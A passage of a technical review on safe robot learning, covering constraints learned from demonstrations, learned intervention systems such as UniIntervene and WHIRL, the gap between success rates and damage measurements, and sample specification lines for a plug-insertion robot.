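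Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, trained a network to output limits on the next action x in each state s, in the form

G(s)x ≤ h(s).

A network learns limits on the robot's actions from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and a safety filter then enforces them. A safe action should satisfy every limit, so its training error is its largest violation. An unsafe action should break at least one limit, so its error is the smallest margin by which it satisfies the limits, or zero if it breaks any.

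For a simulated maze, Pham and colleagues collected 7,228 safe examples from 500 routes that a person steered with a mouse. They made 15,994 unsafe examples by finding moves that ended in failure and by reversing the person's moves. They limit reversal to simple environments. Treating reversed moves as unsafe would be a bad rule for inserting a plug, because backing off is often the right response to a jam. In a second version, a recovery policy restarts from states that may be unsafe and tries to avoid failure. If it repeatedly fails, the action that led to that state counts as unsafe, so using this method on a real bench would mean breaking sockets to learn how much force breaks them.

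Demonstrations normally contain no unsafe examples. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) addresses this by assuming that the person took the most efficient permitted route, so any more efficient route must contain something forbidden. AutoSERL's plug recording shows how this assumption can fail. If efficiency is measured by time, the method would wrongly infer that the policy's faster path broke a rule, because the researchers had recorded an inefficient demonstration.

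*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also uses optimality to learn constraints without unsafe data. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) plans movements with the constraints it learns, including with deformable objects and on real hardware. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, balance caution against more rewarding behaviour "with potentially unsafe steps". That balance may suit some tasks, but it can't enforce a force limit that must hold at every step.

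### Networks that decide when to step in

AutoSERL's recovery mechanism can return the robot to only one path, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't deal with highly diverse failures. The learned intervener in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the June forerunner of UniIntervene++, draws on more experience. A network trained on successful and failed attempts estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. When progress stalls, the system searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries for the most similar situation, and a second policy moves the robot towards the state reached in that recovery.

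Under the published formula, the system intervenes when the weighted average gain over the last eight steps falls below 0.005 per step. A careful insertion spread evenly over 250 steps gains about 0.004 per step, so it would count as stalled, while a rough insertion that progresses quickly would not trigger an intervention. Deng and colleagues designed the system for attempts that are unproductive but not unsafe, and they leave dangerous situations to a human operator.

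Across five tasks, humans controlled 14.6% of steps with UniIntervene, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL. UniIntervene's average success rate was 88% and HIL-SERL's was 81%, but with 100 test attempts per method, that difference could be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues also tested a predictor that looks for signs of failure in camera images. It did poorly when a failed attempt looked almost like a successful one, such as when a memory module isn't quite seated. On a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, it scored 0.33 for the memory module and 0.25 for folding a towel. UniIntervene scored 0.88 in a test on two tasks, but its developers derived the correct answers from their own progress estimates. The score therefore measures how well the network reproduces their definition of a stall, and is little evidence of whether it would notice danger.

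WHIRL, which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, learns from the operator's decisions to take over. The operator takes over by pressing a pedal, and a network learns to predict whether a takeover will happen at the next step. The policy then receives a penalty for actions that make a takeover likely.

Yin and colleagues trained a robot hand with 16 joints on five tasks, using 15 to 30 demonstrations for each. Their method, WHIRL, succeeded in 122 of 130 tests, compared with 93 for a similar method without the prediction network. On a drawer task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, and a more cautious operator would have produced a different policy. This operator took over only when the hand was about to drop an object or leave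 the workspace, so the network had no training signal about excessive force.

Neither system is reliable in unfamiliar states. As published, UniIntervene always retrieves the closest match in its memory, even if nothing there is similar. Deng and colleagues found average similarities above 0.95, but they measured them on the training data. If a plug slips in the gripper for the first time, UniIntervene may move the arm towards a target meant for another problem.

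WHIRL estimates how unfamiliar a state is by comparing the predictions of five models. When the models disagree, it gives all its predictions less weight. If the disagreement is twice the cut-off, the takeover penalty shrinks to about 5% of its normal strength. This stops unreliable predictions from distorting training, but it also nearly removes the warning in the states where an operator would most want one. Yin and colleagues tested only within the region covered by the demonstrations.

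### What these studies measure

Many of these papers describe their methods as safe or as reducing risk. What they measured supports narrower claims:

| Study | Measured | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | Task success and training time | The robot learns with automatic corrections |
| Padalkar (KGRL) | Wall collisions and limit breaches in simulation; contact force on the real robot | Fewer collisions in that simulation, and falling force on that connector |
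| Englert and Toussaint | Failed trials and the force needed to open the door | Fewer failed trials than with the method they compared |
| Pham and colleagues | Reward, which included a penalty for hitting obstacles | Better reward in simulated mazes |
| Deng and colleagues (UniIntervene) | Task success and human takeovers | Less work for the operator |
| Yin and colleagues (WHIRL) | Human takeovers, and success with drops and workspace violations counted as failures | Fewer failures of all kinds combined |

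None of them reports how many parts broke. AutoSERL's insertion policies received force readings as input, so Liu and colleagues could have reported the peak force without adding a sensor. *MDPO* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on robot hands, that most methods emphasise task success and handle safety through penalties or by ending the episode early.

Success rates can't replace these measurements. In another of Padalkar's experiments, a robot learned to press a clamp's five pegs into holes in a table. It reached 100% success in about 70 episodes whether or not the reward penalised force, but it pressed much harder without the penalty.

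Low collision counts can also mislead, for the same reason as low costs in the benchmark of constrained learners. When Padalkar trained simulated robots without built-in limits to pour from a flask, those using one learning algorithm collided in 12 to 20% of episodes and those using another in 2 to 5%, mainly because many in the second group had learned to barely move.

Even if Liu and colleagues had inspected the socket after each of their 50 plug tests and found no damage, they could have concluded only that the damage rate was below about 6%. That figure would also exclude training, when the robot is most likely to break something.

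A developer who uses demonstrations to limit the plug's exploration could add these lines to its specification (the figures are illustrations):

- Corridor: during training, software guides the gripper back when it is more than 2 cm from the nearest recorded path, and stops the arm at 3 cm. The stop stays on after guidance ends.
- Clearance: every recorded path keeps the gripper, plug and cable at least 5 cm from everything except the socket.
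- Recovery: the force limits also apply while the arm retreats or replays a recording.
- Records: for every training episode, the log includes peak force, collisions and damaged parts, whether the policy, the guidance or a person was in control.
- Final check: the finished policy meets the written limits on speed and force near the socket, even if it is faster than the demonstrations.
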